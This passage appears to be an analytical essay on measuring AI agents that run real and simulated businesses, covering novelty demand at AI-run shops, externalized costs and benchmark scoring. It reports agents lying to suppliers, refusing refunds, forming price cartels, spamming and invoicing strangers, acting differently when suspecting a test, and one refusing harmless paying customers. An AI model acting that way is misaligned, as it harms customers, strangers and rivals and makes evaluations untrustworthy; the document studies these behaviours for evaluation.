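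*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalyzed the music data by separating each visitor's decision to listen to a song from the decision to download it after listening. Popularity affected only the first decision. A first visit to a shop is like listening to a song. It shows that the shop got attention, but what customers do afterward should reveal more about its appeal than how many walk in. The analogy isn't exact, because the downloads were free and nobody had to return for a second one.

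Even repeat purchases may be a bad sign. In *Harbingers of Failure*, Anderson, Lin and colleagues (2015) studied new products in a large chain of convenience stores, about 40 percent of which were still on sale three years later. They found that some customers repeatedly bought new products that went on to fail. When these customers' share of a product's early sales rose from 25 to 50 percent, its chance of success fell by 31 percent. Their repeat purchases were an even worse sign than their single ones. These customers did like the products, but their tastes were unusual, so few other people would buy them.

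Repeat purchases are weaker evidence of lasting demand when they come from an unusual group of customers. A shop near an AI company might win loyal customers among people who enjoy testing chatbots, yet have little to offer the rest of the neighborhood. Anyone evaluating the business should therefore check whether returning customers resemble the ones it will need later.

Attention usually fades quickly. *Launch-Day Diffusion* (Kraishan, 2025) followed 138 AI software projects after they appeared on the technology forum Hacker News. On average, they gained 121 stars (public bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub in the first 24 hours, 68 on the second day, and about 20 a day for the rest of the week. A star is free and doesn't show that anyone used the software, so these figures measure attention rather than demand.

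Large launches can follow the same pattern and still lead to a lasting product. Threads, a social network that Meta launched in July 2023, passed 100 million sign-ups in five days. The analytics company Similarweb estimated that Threads' daily users on Android phones fell from 49.3 million two days after the launch to 10.3 million a month later. But Meta reported more than 400 million monthly users in August 2025. A forecast from the first week would have been far too high for the following month, and a forecast from that month's decline would have missed the later growth. Meta could keep sending people to Threads from Instagram, an advantage that a new café doesn't have.

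### A café that boomed for two weeks

Andon Labs opened Andon Café in Stockholm in April 2026. Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini, manages the café, and human baristas make the coffee. In May, news outlets reached opposite conclusions about how it was doing. On May 12, Landymore (2026) wrote in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona was driving the café out of business. Three days later, PYMNTS (2026) published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

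The two reports cover different periods. PYMNTS drew on a post that Andon Labs published on May 4, and its sales figure of 44,000 Swedish kronor (about $4,659) covers only the first 14 days. According to Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm's unusual cafe* (2026), Mona went live on April 18, so those days ended on May 1. Landymore used the Associated Press (2026) figure of more than $5,700 in sales since the opening. By then, less than $5,000 remained of a budget of over $21,000, though Andon Labs hoped that setup costs explained most of the spending.

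Two unusual deals also brought in money during the opening weeks. One customer paid $952 for 300 codes that other people could exchange for free coffee, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the 44,000 kronor includes both payments, they made up 27 percent of it. The café received the money for the coffee at once but still had to serve up to 300 cups. A tester who counted each free cup as a purchase would mistake the people redeeming codes for new paying customers.

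After two months, the café's reported totals were about $9,000 in sales and $15,000 in spending on suppliers. Subtracting each sales total from the next gives the approximate weekly rates:

| Period in 2026 | Days | Sales | Sales per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 18 to May 1 | 14 | $4,659 | $2,330 |
| The same days, without the two deals | 14 | $3,390 | $1,695 |
| May 2 to about May 12 | 11 | $1,041 | $660 |
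| About May 13 to June 17 | 36 | $3,300 | $640 |

The third row is the least certain because the Associated Press may have received its figure some days before May 12, and a 2 percent difference in the exchange rate would change the $1,041 by more than a tenth. Neither problem affects the average for the whole period from May 2 to mid-June, which is about $650 a week. Even without the two deals, weekly sales had therefore fallen by about 60 percent from the opening fortnight. The café's total kept rising during this decline because it counted all past sales.

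Some of the fall in sales may have come from shortages rather than curious visitors losing interest. Landymore describes days when Mona forgot to order bread in time and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. A regular who twice finds no sandwiches may also go elsewhere. A tester could distinguish these explanations by comparing sales on fully stocked days and checking whether customers from the first fortnight had returned. If most of them came only once, when sandwiches were available, poor ordering is unlikely to be the main reason they stayed away.

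Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. Ten purchases would have to average a little over $9 each to match June's sales of about $93 a day. That is plausible if some customers buy lunch, so sales may have stayed level since early summer, or they may have fallen further. Either way, the demand left after the opening was too small to support the café, even with Andon Labs paying much of its running costs.

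Reports differ on how many customers knew about Mona. Business Today wrote in the first weeks that most customers didn't know an AI managed the café. The Associated Press found patrons who were amused by the idea. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), based on a visit in June, describes a café that looks like any other from the outside. These accounts are compatible, since most customers may have been passersby who wanted coffee, while a few people interested in Mona provided much of the revenue. The customer who bought 300 free coffees spent as much as perhaps a hundred ordinary customers, so a tester should measure the share of revenue that comes from people interested in the AI, as well as their share of customers.

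### A boutique in the news

Andon Market, in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, also opened in April 2026, but it has been open about its AI manager. On its home page, it calls itself the city's first AI-owned boutique and lists the New York Times, USA Today and NBC News among the outlets that have covered it. It sells books, candles, games and art prints. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Andon Labs gave the agent, called Luna, $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

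Thirteen days after the opening, Luna reported growing revenue in its post *On Running a Real Business*, but noted that novelty brings people in only once and that quality has to bring them back. Thirteen days is too short a period to tell whether novelty or quality caused the growth. A front-page story in the New York Times that month could have brought in more people each day even if no one returned.

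Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that some customers during those weeks had gone out of their way to see the experiment, while others learned about it only when they walked in. The store lead told Axios that the staff weren't pushing sales and were watching to see what went right or wrong. Publicity may therefore have raised sales, while the staff's focus on observing may have lowered them.

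The attention returned in August, when Luna dismissed an employee. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, called the shop a marketing tool for Andon Labs and admitted that covering the story amplified it. Publicity from mistakes can therefore bring a shop like this new customers, whereas an ordinary boutique would be unlikely to get national coverage for mismanaging its staff.

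The publicity had not made the shop profitable by the date Luna predicted. In September, about five months after the opening, Schäfer reported in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that it was losing money. New shops often lose money in their first year, so the losses don't prove that customers had no interest in its goods, but they do mean that the curious visitors of April and August hadn't spent enough to cover its costs.

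Curiosity could in principle support a business for years. Many tourist attractions depend on people who come once, and San Francisco has a steady supply of tourists. A shop that relied on curiosity would need a stable number of new visitors each month instead of many repeat customers. But it would have to stay unusual, because few people would cross town to see an AI-managed boutique if the city had fifty of them. Anyone who used Andon Market's sales to predict how well agents could run ordinary shops would have to subtract sales to visitors who came because it was among the first shops run by an AI.

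### Customers who work at an AI company

The longest record comes from Project Vend, a small shop that Anthropic and Andon Labs set up in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop under the name Claudius and took requests over the company's chat system. One employee asked why Claudius gave Anthropic staff a 25 percent discount when they made up about 99 percent of its customers. Claudius agreed that this was a problem and announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

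In this first phase, the shop lost money on items customers wanted out of curiosity. One employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others followed, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The biggest fall in the shop's net value came from buying many metal cubes and selling them at a loss. Employees also talked Claudius into giving some goods away. It ignored better opportunities, such as an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. The cubes sold well, but because they were priced below cost, their sales didn't show whether customers would buy them at a profitable price.

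Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the recovery in the second phase, when newer versions of Claude ran the shop, could see what they had paid for each item, and had instructions to check costs and delivery times before naming a price. By the end of that phase, the business rarely had a losing week, and it had added a second machine in San Francisco and opened in New York and London.

It is hard to say how much of the recovery came from better management, because the customers changed along with the models, tools and instructions. Employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, and an AI shop in the office had come to seem normal. The profit graph also combines all locations, so it doesn't show whether people around the original refrigerator were buying more or the new offices accounted for the increase.

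Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try the setups from both phases. Testing both setups on customers who have seen neither is a good way to remove the effect of fading novelty. But the reporters were trying to get goods for free, so their purchases are better evidence of how easily people could trick the agents than of what customers would buy on an ordinary day.

Project Vend probably has real repeat demand, since employees kept buying for months after the novelty had begun to wear off. That demand might not exist elsewhere, because the customers share an employer, work near the machine and know the product better than almost anyone. The most popular custom item was a stress ball with Anthropic's name on it, which an accounting firm's staff would have little reason to buy. A machine run by the same agent at an accounting firm of similar size would be a better guide to how the business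 would do in general.

### Finding the customers who would come anyway

Several comparisons would come close to showing whether a customer would have visited an ordinary shop, which a tester can't reliably learn by asking her.

The simplest test is to compare the return rate of customers who first came during a burst of publicity with that of customers who first came in a quiet week. The tester should exclude staff, investors, journalists and anyone using a free voucher, and should choose a return period that suits the business, perhaps two weeks for a café and three months for a boutique. Distinguishing a return rate of 20 percent from one of 30 percent takes about 300 customers in each group. With fewer than ten purchases a day, Andon Café would need more than a month to see 300 customers, and much longer if many of the purchases came from regulars.

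Repeat purchases are the wrong measure for some businesses. In Make Me a Million-Bench, two or three of Claude's customers bought printed funeral programs, and few people who buy these will need more the following month. Such a business lasts if it keeps attracting new customers for less than the profit they bring, or if funeral homes recommend it. The tester should track how many new customers arrive each month, where they come from, and what it costs to reach them.

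Measuring sales outside press weeks is easier because it requires only daily totals. Andon Labs could compare Andon Market's sales in the two weeks before the stories about the firing with those in the two weeks after. If an ordinary week brought in $2,000 and a press week $5,000, the press added about $3,000, and only the $2,000 should go into a forecast. The tester has to define press weeks in advance, or any good week could be labeled an exception afterward. Some people visit a month after reading a story, so sales in quiet weeks will still include some of its effect. Counting online searches for the shop's name can show when interest has faded.

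It also helps to look at buyers who don't know about the agent. A cashier can ask customers whether they had heard anything about the shop before coming, but only after they have paid, because asking earlier would alert them that there was something to hear. Purchases by people who hadn't heard anything give a cautious estimate of ordinary demand, since some of those who had heard would have come anyway. Selling the same goods through an online marketplace under an unfamiliar name would provide a similar check without questioning anyone.

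A matched shop without the label would separate the agent's skill from its fame. Suppose a tester opens three similar shops in similar streets. An agent runs the first with full publicity, the same agent runs the second without any, and a human manager runs the third, also without publicity. Invented weekly sales might look like this:

| Shop | Manager | Publicity | Weekly sales |
|---|---|---|---|
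| First | Agent | Yes | $4,000 |
| Second | Agent | No | $2,200 |
| Third | Human | No | $2,500 |

Comparing only the first and third shops would put the agent $1,500 ahead. The second shop shows that publicity added $1,800 and that, without publicity, the agent sold $300 less than the human manager. A real test would need several shops of each kind, since a bus stop or a closed road could easily cause a difference of $300 a week. Deceiving the people involved would also be wrong, so employees and suppliers need to know who manages the shop, and staff should answer honestly if customers ask. The tester only has to avoid using the agent to attract customers.

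To test the effect of advertising separately in a benchmark like MMM-Bench, where every sale came through Google Ads, a tester could switch the ads off in randomly chosen cities and compare sales there with sales elsewhere. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, reported that when eBay stopped paying for ads on searches for its own name, 99.5 percent of the lost clicks came back through ordinary search results, since those customers were already looking for eBay.

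A new business with no reputation would probably lose nearly all its sales if it stopped advertising, but that alone doesn't make it a failure. If it spends $20 on ads for each customer and earns a $30 margin on each, it can keep buying customers at a profit. That profit may shrink, because ad prices rise when competitors bid for the same searches, and the first ads may reach the people who are easiest to persuade. A tester can check for this by raising the ad budget in steps. If the first $200 brings in ten customers and the next $200 brings in only four, each of those four costs $50, which is more than the margin, and the business is already larger than its demand can support.

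## Costs that fall on other people or on the experimenter

A business's accounts include its advertising bills but leave out externalized costs, which are borne by people outside the business, such as an experimenter who pays for the agent's computing or a stranger who has to delete its emails. An agent can therefore report a profit even when other people have lost more than it earned.

### A full account of a run

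To include these costs, a tester can start with the reported profit and adjust it:

F = P − C − H − K − X + G

P is the profit in the business's own accounts. C, H and K are the computing, human help and use of capital that the experimenter supplies free. X is the harm to customers, strangers and rivals, and G is any benefit to other people that they did not pay for. As with durable value, a tester should measure X and G against what would have happened without the business.

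Computing is the easiest cost to add because providers publish their prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the fees for one simulated year as $810 with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Sol averaged $14,428, $1,087 less than Astra. Subtracting the fees shrinks Astra's lead to $381, which is less than one standard error however we read the ± figure beside Astra's average. This subtraction mixes real fees with simulated sales, so it makes sense only if a real vending machine would earn about as much. List prices also include the provider's profit, so they overstate what the computing costs society.

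Human help is harder to price, since testers seldom record how long it takes. Astra asked for help 21 times in Make Me a Million-Bench. If each request had taken someone 15 minutes at $40 an hour, the help would have cost $210, and Astra's average loss per business would have been $131 instead of $89. A tester could charge the agent for each request, but the agent might then guess at something a short question would have settled.

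Free capital costs the experimenter what the money could have earned elsewhere, because the experimenter gets back whatever the agent doesn't spend. At 10 percent a year, $2,100 costs less than $2 for three days, which an experimenter can ignore. At the same rate, the $100,000 that Andon Labs gave the agent at Andon Market costs $10,000 a year, which is a lot for a small boutique to earn.

### Sales taken from a rival

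Many of the gains and losses in X and G cancel. If a customer pays a dollar more for the same drink, the seller gains the dollar the customer loses. Economists call this a transfer. A true cost uses up something valuable, such as electricity, materials or somebody's time.

*Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) showed that too many firms can enter a market because each new firm counts the sales it takes from rivals as gains. Suppose a machine sells 100 drinks a day at $2, and each drink costs $1.20 to supply. An agent installs a second machine that sells the same drinks and costs $20 a day to run. Competition lowers the price to $1.90, total sales rise to 110, and each machine sells 55.

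| Who is affected | Change per day |
|---|---|
| The agent's business | +$18.50 |
| The owner of the first machine | −$41.50 |
| Customers | +$10.50 |
| Everyone together | −$12.50 |

The agent reports a profit, but the only new value comes from the ten extra drinks. They are worth about $7.50 more than they cost to supply, while the second machine costs $20. The other changes move money between the two owners and their customers.

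For a small new firm whose product is identical to its rivals', Mankiw and Whinston's result comes down to

gain to society ≈ new firm's profit − margin per sale × sales its rivals lose

Here the formula gives $18.50 − $0.70 × 45, or −$13, which is close to the exact figure. By the same formula, taking sales from a rival is harmless if competition has already pushed prices down to cost, because the margin is then zero and the rival loses nothing when a customer leaves.

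The result can reverse when products differ. If the 45 customers who switched liked the new machine's drinks 40 cents better, they would gain another $18 a day, and society would be $5.50 better off. Mankiw and Whinston point out that a firm usually can't charge for all the variety it adds, so a market can also have too few firms. A tester therefore can't simply subtract rivals' losses from an agent's profit.

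### Seven agents with $300 each

Real-money tests have more to include in X because the agents contact real strangers. In September 2026, Bottleneck Labs published the results of an experiment in which seven agents each received $300, a computer and up to 72 hours to make money. The agents made 27,053 tool calls in total. Their advertisements appeared 76 times, and their websites attracted 11 genuine visitors and no users. Almost every agent chose to spend most of its time asleep, and one, running on Meta's Muse, slept for more than 40 hours straight.

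The agents were far more active by email, sending 2,797 messages. The agent running on Grok 4.5 set up a résumé-rewriting service called ApplyBoost and collected about 780 addresses of people who had posted on Hacker News that they were looking for work. Some replied telling it to stop. One started a public thread to ask who else was getting the messages, which were arriving about three times a day. The agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol offered to repair companies' web pages within 48 hours and got no replies to its first 20 messages.

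The Qwen 3.8 agent sold audits of public software projects. It wrote some free reports, mailed them to the projects' owners, and then sent its 50 invoices, for between $49 and $599 each. In its recorded reasoning, it considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive and concluded that sending one was "a legitimate sales action." Grok's agent sent another $81 of unsolicited invoices, bringing the total to $12,431. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents after learning what they were doing, so an unsupervised run might have caused more harm.

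The seven accounts fell from $2,100 to $1,740.20, a loss of about $360. Computing cost around $2,800, nearly eight times as much. Any estimate of the recipients' losses depends on guesses about their time. If an hour is worth $30 and each email took 5 to 30 seconds, the emails cost them about $120 to $700. If they also spent ten minutes working out what each of Qwen's invoices was for, that would add $250.

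| Item | Estimated change | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside revenue | $0 | |
| Spending from the seven accounts | −$360 | Bottleneck Labs |
| Computing | −$2,800 | Bottleneck Labs |
| Time spent on 2,797 emails | −$120 to −$700 | Recipients |
| Time spent on 50 invoices | −$250 | Recipients |
| Total | −$3,530 to −$4,110 | |

The total leaves out the staff time needed to set up the experiment, answer complaints and void the invoices. It also leaves out the value of the free audits, which belongs in G. One developer publicly called his audit useful, but he had received it in exchange for agreeing to post about the service. The audits would have had to be worth thousands of dollars to bring the total up to zero.

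If one stranger had paid a $599 invoice, Qwen would have finished first, because no other agent had any outside revenue to add to its $300. The payment would also have exceeded the seven agents' combined spending from their accounts, giving the group a profit of about $239 before computing and card fees. But the total including losses to other people would not have improved, because the stranger would have lost the $599 that Qwen gained. She might also have disputed the charge a few weeks later, after the 72 hours were over.

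Recording a payment as a transfer doesn't make it acceptable, since theft is also a transfer. The total of gains and losses doesn't show who lost or whether they agreed to it. A tester should therefore list any transfers that people did not knowingly accept, even if they cancel out in the total.

### Refunds, invented quotes and price floors

An agent that cheats the simulated customers in Vending-Bench 2 hurts nobody, but its conduct is still evidence of how it might treat real ones. The only goal in the prompt is to make money, so refusing a refund raises the agent's score.

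Claude Opus 4.6, which Andon Labs tested in early 2026, treated avoiding refunds as a strategy. According to Claude World, the model's review of its year listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes and put the savings at hundreds of dollars. Savings of $300 would have been about 4 percent of its score, an average balance of about $8,017. Inc. reports that the model offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided against it. The model also told a supplier that it bought 500 units a month exclusively from that company, although it was also ordering from competitors, and got a 40 percent discount.

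Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents operate machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. There, Opus 4.6 organized its rivals into a price-fixing cartel. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview also formed cartels and lied about paying refunds. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and after one agreement it raised the price of its main drinks by about 34 percent.

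A similar price increase shows how much of a cartel's gain is a transfer from customers. Suppose machines competing at one spot sell the invented drink, which costs $1 to supply, for $1.50, and together sell 13.75 cans a day. They agree to charge $2, and sales fall to ten. The sellers gain $3.13 a day and the customers lose $5.94. Of that loss, $5 is the extra they pay the sellers for the ten cans they still buy. Society loses the difference, $2.81 a day, because customers no longer buy 3.75 cans that were worth more to them than they cost to supply.

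Cartels also make it hard to count misconduct, because a tester who counts both price fixing and broken agreements would penalize an agent for joining a cartel and again for leaving it. In a July 2026 Arena round, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15, then charged $2.14 as soon as the others agreed. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5's water sales then fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation, then matched the new price. Sol demanded that the simulated management punish Opus, but the management never intervened. By breaking its promise, Sol deceived its rivals but also saved customers a cent a bottle.

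Newer models differ widely and have not become steadily more honest. Andon Labs found no lies to suppliers by Opus 4.8, but that model's successors went back to lying. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later tried it in the same run. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, chance would still produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The evidence is clearer for Opus 5, which proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it still lied to suppliers and refused refunds.

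These are the average balances in the single-agent test, with the conduct that Andon Labs found in either version:

| Model | Average balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Joined or proposed cartels in every Arena game |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
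| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | Lied to suppliers and customers, organized a cartel |

Astra's result shows that an agent can earn the most without lying, but not that lying is unprofitable, because Astra may simply be better at the job. The low score of the more honest Opus 4.8 doesn't show that honesty reduces profit either, because Opus 4.8 also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did and often left its machine nearly empty. Lying clearly paid in individual deals. For example, Opus 5.5 was buying soda at $1.35 a can when it told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. On 1,000 cans, that would move $350 from the supplier to the agent. Andon Labs could measure how lying affects the final balance by running the same model on the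 same seeds with and without a rule against false statements.

Such a rule would also show how much of the misconduct comes from the prompt. An agent told only to maximize its balance might reasonably think it is playing a board game in which bluffing is accepted. But a business owner would probably give much the same instruction without meaning for the agent to cheat customers.

Agents may also behave differently because they know they are in a test. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying a customer who was part of the simulation. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), the later Fable 5.2 remembered reading the paper on Vending-Bench, took customers' complaints for test questions and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It placed only small orders and finished 12th. An agent might therefore treat real customers better than simulated ones, or worse if it behaved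 well in the simulation because it suspected a test. The emails and invoices in Bottleneck Labs' experiment show that at least some agents mistreat real people too.

### Training a model to win sales

Misconduct may become more common if developers train models on business results. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote two sales pitches for the same product, based on real Amazon descriptions of electronics. Twenty simulated customers, played by another language model, read both pitches and chose one. In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the pitch that most customers preferred. In the other, which El and Zou call text feedback, it also learned to predict the customers' comments. They compared the trained and untrained models on 1,024 new products and had a stronger model check each pitch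 against the product description.

| Model and training | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Misleading pitches before training | Misleading pitches after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, imitation | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, imitation | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

Before training, for example, one model left out what a watch case was made of. After training with text feedback, it described the case as silicone, a material the product description did not mention. Models made such claims despite instructions to be truthful.

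El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Llama's 6.3-point gain came with a 5.7 percent rise in misleading pitches, while the 14 percent rise came with a gain of 5.9 points. The absolute increases are also small. With one pitch per product, a 14 percent rise means about 27 misleading pitches instead of 23, and chance alone would typically cause a difference of about seven. For Qwen, the number rose from about 9 to 15 with almost no gain in sales. Misleading pitches increased in all four results, but none is convincing on its own.

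The extra misleading pitches also can't explain most of Llama's success. With text feedback, it won about 59 more contests per thousand than an equal rival would, but wrote only about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Better writing and any exaggeration too mild for the checker to catch probably explain most of the gain. Real people also preferred the trained model's descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

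El and Zou found stronger evidence when they trained the models to write popular social media posts. With text feedback, the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, a rise that is hard to explain by chance. Llama's share, however, fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent. Across sales, elections and social media, harmful content increased on average in most comparisons, so the risk is real, but its size depends heavily on the model and the task.

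*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a later study of bargaining, supports the general concern but doesn't repeat the sales experiment. It reports that agents, some of them further trained, used strategic deception in simulated negotiations, and it warns of the same risk when developers train agents to maximize financial gain. Neither study shows how much a large current model would change if its developer trained it on the profits of a simulated shop for a year.

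### When a payment shows that the customer gained

Customers who pay freely must expect to be better off, which is a good argument for money scores in most ordinary sales. But the argument depends on what the buyer knows, whether she can undo a mistake, and who else the sale affects.

Suppose a watch case costs the seller $6 and sells for $12. A buyer would value a silicone case at $15, but this one is stiff plastic, worth only $5 to her. She would not buy it if she knew the material. If the seller tells her it is silicone, she pays $12 and loses $7. The seller makes $6, so the sale adds $6 to the score while destroying $1 of value overall.

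A refund that works limits a buyer's loss to the trouble of returning the product, as long as she discovers the problem in time. If returning the case takes $2 worth of trouble, she will return it and lose $2 instead of $7. Purchases that customers choose to keep are therefore much better evidence of value than sales on the day of purchase. An agent that ignores complaints removes both the protection and the evidence. The tester also has to wait until the refund period ends before counting the money.

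Even when customers are well informed and can get refunds, their purchases don't show how a business affects people outside the sale. If two of the job seekers had bought ApplyBoost's service and loved it, hundreds of others would still have received emails they didn't want. Suppose each of the two sales created $40 of value, and the service sent one email to each of 780 people. At 30 seconds per email and $30 an hour, the recipients would spend $195 worth of time reading them, more than twice the $80 that the sales created.

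A voluntary purchase also doesn't show how much value the agent added. People who buy a $2 drink from a cartel prefer it to no drink, but they would have paid $1.50 without the cartel's price agreement.

### Three ways to count harm

A tester who wants the score to reflect harm can subtract a penalty for each harmful act, void the score when an agent breaks a rule, or publish a separate figure for misconduct.

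Charging an agent for the harm it does to others keeps its result in one number and counts a serious injury more than a minor nuisance. If an unwanted email takes 30 seconds of the recipient's time, valued at $30 an hour, the charge is 25 cents. An agent selling a $49 report would then need one sale for every 196 emails to cover the charge, which would discourage most mass mailing. But an agent can treat the charge as a fee and send as many emails as it can afford. Some harms have no sensible price, and an agent can gain by hiding the ones that do. If a false claim adds $40 in profit and the tester catches one in five, the penalty has to exceed $200 to make lying unprofitable on average.

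Customers' behavior in a simulated market can include such a penalty. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), AI merchants revise their product listings over several rounds to maximize long-run sales. Fabricated claims lower a merchant's star rating, which reduces its sales. The link between fabrication and ratings isn't in the prompt, so the merchants have to learn it from the results. This resembles how an honest shop earns its reputation, but the penalty works only if customers can detect the false claims and the business lasts long enough to lose sales because of them.

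Voiding the score suits acts that no profit could excuse, such as billing strangers for work they didn't order. The tester doesn't have to estimate the damage, and the agent can't make up for a violation by earning more. MMM-Bench's ban on unsolicited sales approaches could work this way. However, a small violation voids the score just as a large one does, so an agent that has already broken a rule has no score left to protect. Fear of a violation can also make an agent refuse harmless business, as Astra did when it turned away paying customers in MMM-Bench.

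A run voided for cheating must stay in the average, just as a bankrupt run must. Suppose good and bad markets are equally common, and an agent makes $5,000 in good ones and $1,000 in bad ones, cheating only in the bad ones. If the tester drops the runs in which it cheated, the agent's average rises from $3,000 to $5,000, so the agent can erase bad results by cheating. Counting each voided run as a loss of the full opening capital removes that incentive.

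A separate figure lets readers decide how much each harm matters. Andon Labs does something similar by ranking models on money and describing their misconduct in other publications. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that it monitors agents' abilities and misbehavior separately, and that its network of real vending machines was still small enough for staff to check almost every customer interaction. This is difficult in larger tests, since spending ten seconds reading about each of the 27,053 tool uses in the seven-agent experiment would take 75 hours. And if developers train only on the money score, a separate misconduct figure has no effect on what their models learn.

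The figure also depends on what the tester counts. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or deliberately made one up. An agent could therefore keep its false statements from being counted as lies by not looking up the true price before it writes. Totals can also mislead. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, so it had more chances to propose a cartel. Andon Labs therefore also compared the share of emails that tried to coordinate prices, and Fable 5's share was still more than double Opus 4.8's.

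Given both an agent's profit and the number of harms it caused, a reader can work out how costly each harm would have to be to change the ranking. If one agent earns $5,000 after sending 200 unwanted emails and another earns $4,400 without sending any, the second is better if each email does more than $3 of harm. At 25 cents an email, the first would still be $550 ahead. If the first agent had also sent a single fraudulent invoice, a tester who voids such runs would rank it last.

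## How simulated markets decide what succeeds

In a simulated market, bad conduct costs an agent money only if the simulator includes a consequence for it. A real customer who gets a shoddy product can return it, warn her friends, complain to a regulator or never come back, but a simulated customer can do these things only if the programmer provided for them. A high score therefore shows skill at business only to the extent that the simulator resembles a real market.

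### From a poor product to lost sales

E-Commerce Bench, the simulation of online shops, has a fairly complete chain of consequences. Fan and colleagues gave each product a normal return rate. Defective stock comes back at least 40 percent of the time, and charging 30 percent more than the market's reference price multiplies the return rate by 1.5. Returns lower the store's reputation, which in turn multiplies demand for everything the store sells. For a long-established store that ships every order on time, the multiplier is about

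reputation = 1 − 0.6 × share of recent sales returned

Imagine such a store choosing between two versions of a product. The sound version costs ¥70, sells for ¥100 and has a 10 percent return rate. At full reputation, customers would order 100 a week. The poor version costs ¥30 and the store charges ¥130, at which customers would order 75 a week. Its return rate is 40 percent times 1.5, or 60 percent. Leaving out shipping and fees, the weekly profits are:

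| Consequences in the simulator | Sound product | Poor product |
|---|---|---|
| None | ¥3,000 | ¥7,500 |
| Returns | ¥2,700 | ¥3,000 |
| Returns and reputation | ¥2,538 | ¥1,920 |

The sound product earns more only when the simulator includes the whole chain from returns to ratings to later sales. If returns damaged the store's rating but customers ignored the rating, the second row would apply again and the agent would earn more by selling the poor product. The same is true in the final days of a run, because a bad reputation can't reduce sales after the run ends. E-Commerce Bench at least deducts refunds still pending when the year ends. Without that rule, a last-minute sale of poor goods would pay as well as in the first row.

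Other details weaken the chain. A returned item goes back into the warehouse, and the store can resell it even if it is defective. If the store in the example had to throw away its 45 returned items each week, the ¥3,000 would shrink to ¥1,650. Reputation also grows with the number of items shipped, whatever their quality. A new store starts with a multiplier of about 0.35. After shipping 1,000 items, it would have about 0.89 with a 10 percent return rate and 0.59 with a 60 percent return rate. A store with a long record of poor goods therefore still attracts more demand than an honest newcomer. Old complaints also fade, keeping only a tenth of their weight after two weeks.

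Finally, the simulator limits how much each store and each product category can sell. In one case that Fan and colleagues describe, these limits cut the expected sales of an accessory from 128 to 9. If the reputation multiplier of a store with demand that far above its limits fell from 0.94 to 0.64, the store's sales would drop by no more than about 6 percent, compared with 32 percent without the limits. A penalty for bad conduct can therefore have almost no effect on the most successful stores.

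### A year of online trading

Each agent in E-Commerce Bench starts with ¥100,000 and trades for a simulated year. It can run up to four stores at once, chosen from 12 types, and has 18 tools for tasks such as finding products, bargaining with suppliers, setting prices and shipping orders. Almost every action uses part of a ten-hour working day. The 6,886 products and 576 suppliers are based on data from Taobao and Tmall, two large Chinese marketplaces owned by Alibaba. Demand depends on the price, the day of the week, the season, promotions, the store's reputation and events such as storms. For example, a heat wave in July triples demand for appliances.

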